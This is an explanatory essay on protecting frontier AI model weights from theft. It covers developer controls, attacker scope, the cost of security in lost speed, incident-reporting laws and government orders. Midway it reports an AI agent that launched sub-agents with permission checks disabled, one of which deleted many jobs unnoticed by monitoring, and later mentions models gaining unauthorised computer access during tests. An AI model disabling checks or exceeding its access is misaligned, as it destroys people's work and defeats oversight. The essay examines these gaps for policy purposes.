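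Anthropic had already acknowledged much of this in August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's close reading of the company's report, explains that Anthropic designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or governments that combine several zero-days (software flaws still unknown to the software's makers). Anthropic added that no frontier developer can currently stop these attackers. This admission is stronger grounds for concern than the newspaper's ratings, because the company had little to gain by exaggerating its weakness.

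Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including egress limits, two-person approval and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. It removed its caveats about six of them from the public version and didn't say which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a given control protects every copy of the weights or only some. The secrecy is understandable, because a thief might benefit from knowing, for example, if an egress limit didn't cover every cluster.

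An incident in the same document shows how monitoring can miss unusual activity near sensitive systems. An Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A program that only copied files might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably prevent a repeat, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

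Anthropic also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it makes distillation harder and checks its customers more carefully.

#### Which attackers count?

A security standard is easier to meet if it excludes the most capable attackers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and differs from RAND's SL3.

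*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company probably misses even this standard. The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with similar resources. The critique mainly argues that this exclusion doesn't cover employees of the large cloud companies whose machines Anthropic uses, such as Amazon and Google. The argument depends partly on how one reads the exclusion, and an independent audit could settle it much better than an exchange between the company and its critics. The critique still identifies a real difficulty, since a developer that rents computers has to consider insiders at the cloud company as well as its own.

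#### Does stricter security cost too much speed?

Rosen thinks better protection would require companies to isolate systems, strengthen controls on suppliers and restrict what employees can see, all of which could slow development. Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months.

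Six weeks is about 23 percent of a six-month lead and 12 percent of a 12-month lead. If a theft would erase the whole lead, a six-week delay must lower the probability of theft by more than about 12 to 23 percentage points to preserve more of the lead than it uses up. That is a large reduction for one delay. But this rough calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model and the protection that the security improvements would give later models. It also considers only the country's lead. A company whose closest rival is also American may care much more about losing six weeks than about the national lead.

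Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, concluded that companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", Free Press Journal reports. RAND intended its five security levels as guidelines and warned against treating them as requirements or part of a compliance regime. Lawmakers who wanted to require a particular level would need more precise tests than RAND has provided. In May 2024, RAND judged that companies could achieve several priorities within a year, including storing weights centrally, authorising fewer people to access them and setting up programmes to detect insider threats. A legal duty to take those steps would be easier to enforce than a duty to reach RAND's third level, SL3.

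### Must a company report a suspected theft?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

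The definition of an incident covers unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could therefore know that someone had stolen a complete copy of its best model and have no duty to report the theft under that part of the law until somebody was hurt. If a foreign state quietly used the copy for its own research, that duty might never arise.

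New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 treated a theft of weights as an incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The deadline ran from when the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's, so it is doubtful that a theft without injury still counts.

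Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Audits may do more for weight security than incident reports, because auditors can find a missing control before anyone exploits the gap.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers theft most directly. Companies can sign the code to demonstrate that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code lists exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories have five days to send a first report once they know, or think it reasonably likely, that their model was involved in such a breach.

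| Rule | Does a theft count if nobody is hurt? | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Doubtful since the amendments | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Yes | 5 days |

None of these deadlines is short enough to help stop a theft that takes only hours. A report three or five days later can still help investigators find the thief and allow other developers to look for the same intruder, but only if the authorities pass on the details.

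Lawmakers could require reports on weaker suspicion, but many would be false alarms. In the earlier example, a single alert raised the probability of theft to 8.3 percent, so if every company reported at that point, about 11 in 12 reports would be false. Lawmakers could instead require a confidential report whenever a company isolates its weights because of a suspected theft. Most reports from companies that followed the earlier threshold of 80 percent would then be correct. But a company might hesitate to isolate its weights if that meant involving the regulator.

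SB 53's penalties create a similar problem, because they encourage companies to keep their promises but also to make them vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own published framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A prosecutor could check whether a company had encrypted its weights to a named standard, but it would be much harder to prove that the company had broken a promise to use "appropriate" security. The maximum fine per violation is also small, at a little over 1 percent of the $78 million that RAND cites as the cost of training GPT-4.

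Congress may replace these state laws. In August 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes as essentially a federal version of SB 53 and RAISE, including their incident reports. If the bill copied California's definition, the gap for thefts that cause no injury would extend to the whole country.

### Is disclosure enough?

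Amodei proposed a federal law requiring companies to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, supports disclosure but doubts that it would do much against a foreign intelligence service. Secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months, so a government that waits for evidence of a serious theft will start building them too late.

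Opponents of stricter rules reply that companies already have strong incentives to protect their most valuable property, and that regulation would slow the American companies the government wants to keep ahead. The first point is partly right, since Anthropic redirected much of its workforce without any law requiring it. But the company has an incentive to prevent only its own losses, and both companies still appear unable to stop a capable state.

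Amodei has since called for much more than disclosure. His November 2026 essay, as summarised by Mathur, proposes that companies be required to assess security risks before they start training a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and regulators could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable. This would move part of the decision outside the company, but that part would still be made before training or release. Someone would also have to decide what to do during a suspected theft, which could happen at any hour.

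### What governments can add or impose

Intelligence agencies may know which companies a foreign service is targeting, and Rosen wants developers to have access to classified threat assessments. Even an assessment that names no account or server could justify raising the company's prior estimate of the risk of theft and responding more strongly to the next alert. As with the government warnings discussed earlier, these assessments may be late or vague. The company also needs someone with a security clearance and the authority to change the thresholds.

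Legislators can ask for information that reporting laws don't cover. In letters sent in late September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna asked about all known theft attempts. His request is much broader than SB 53's reporting requirement because it includes failed attempts and thefts that injured nobody. A full answer would help companies estimate the prior probability of theft.

A letter from a member of Congress doesn't compel an answer. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, members of Congress sent it a list of questions. A follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar says Anthropic failed to answer several of them fully, including whether it could now confirm that the three incidents it had found in 141,006 test runs were the only ones. Those incidents didn't involve stolen weights, but a company asked about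 thefts would have even more reason to answer cautiously.

Governments can also order restrictions. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the department's national security concerns as "undefined". *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic complied by taking both models offline, days after introducing them. Two weeks later, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

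The directive governed who could use the models, not who could read or copy their weights. According to ai.rud.is, the two models have identical weights and differ in the safeguards around them. The government's partial reversal therefore allowed some people to use those weights with fewer safeguards, while the model with more safeguards remained unavailable. An order to protect weights from theft would have dealt with storage, copying and staff access.

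The government acted because officials worried that the models could help hackers find and exploit software flaws. But the security expert Alex Stamos reviewed an analysis of Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks that other publicly available models didn't also present. Trahan objected that the administration was deciding company by company who could have access, with no law, process or oversight.

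The case is still relevant to a suspected theft because it shows that a government can make a developer withdraw a model very quickly, and that the effect can be much wider than the order. The directive named foreign nationals, but every customer lost access. A developer that can't separate one group of users from another has to shut out all of them. Similarly, a developer that received an urgent order about its weights would have to cut off everyone's access to them if it couldn't restrict a single cluster or team.
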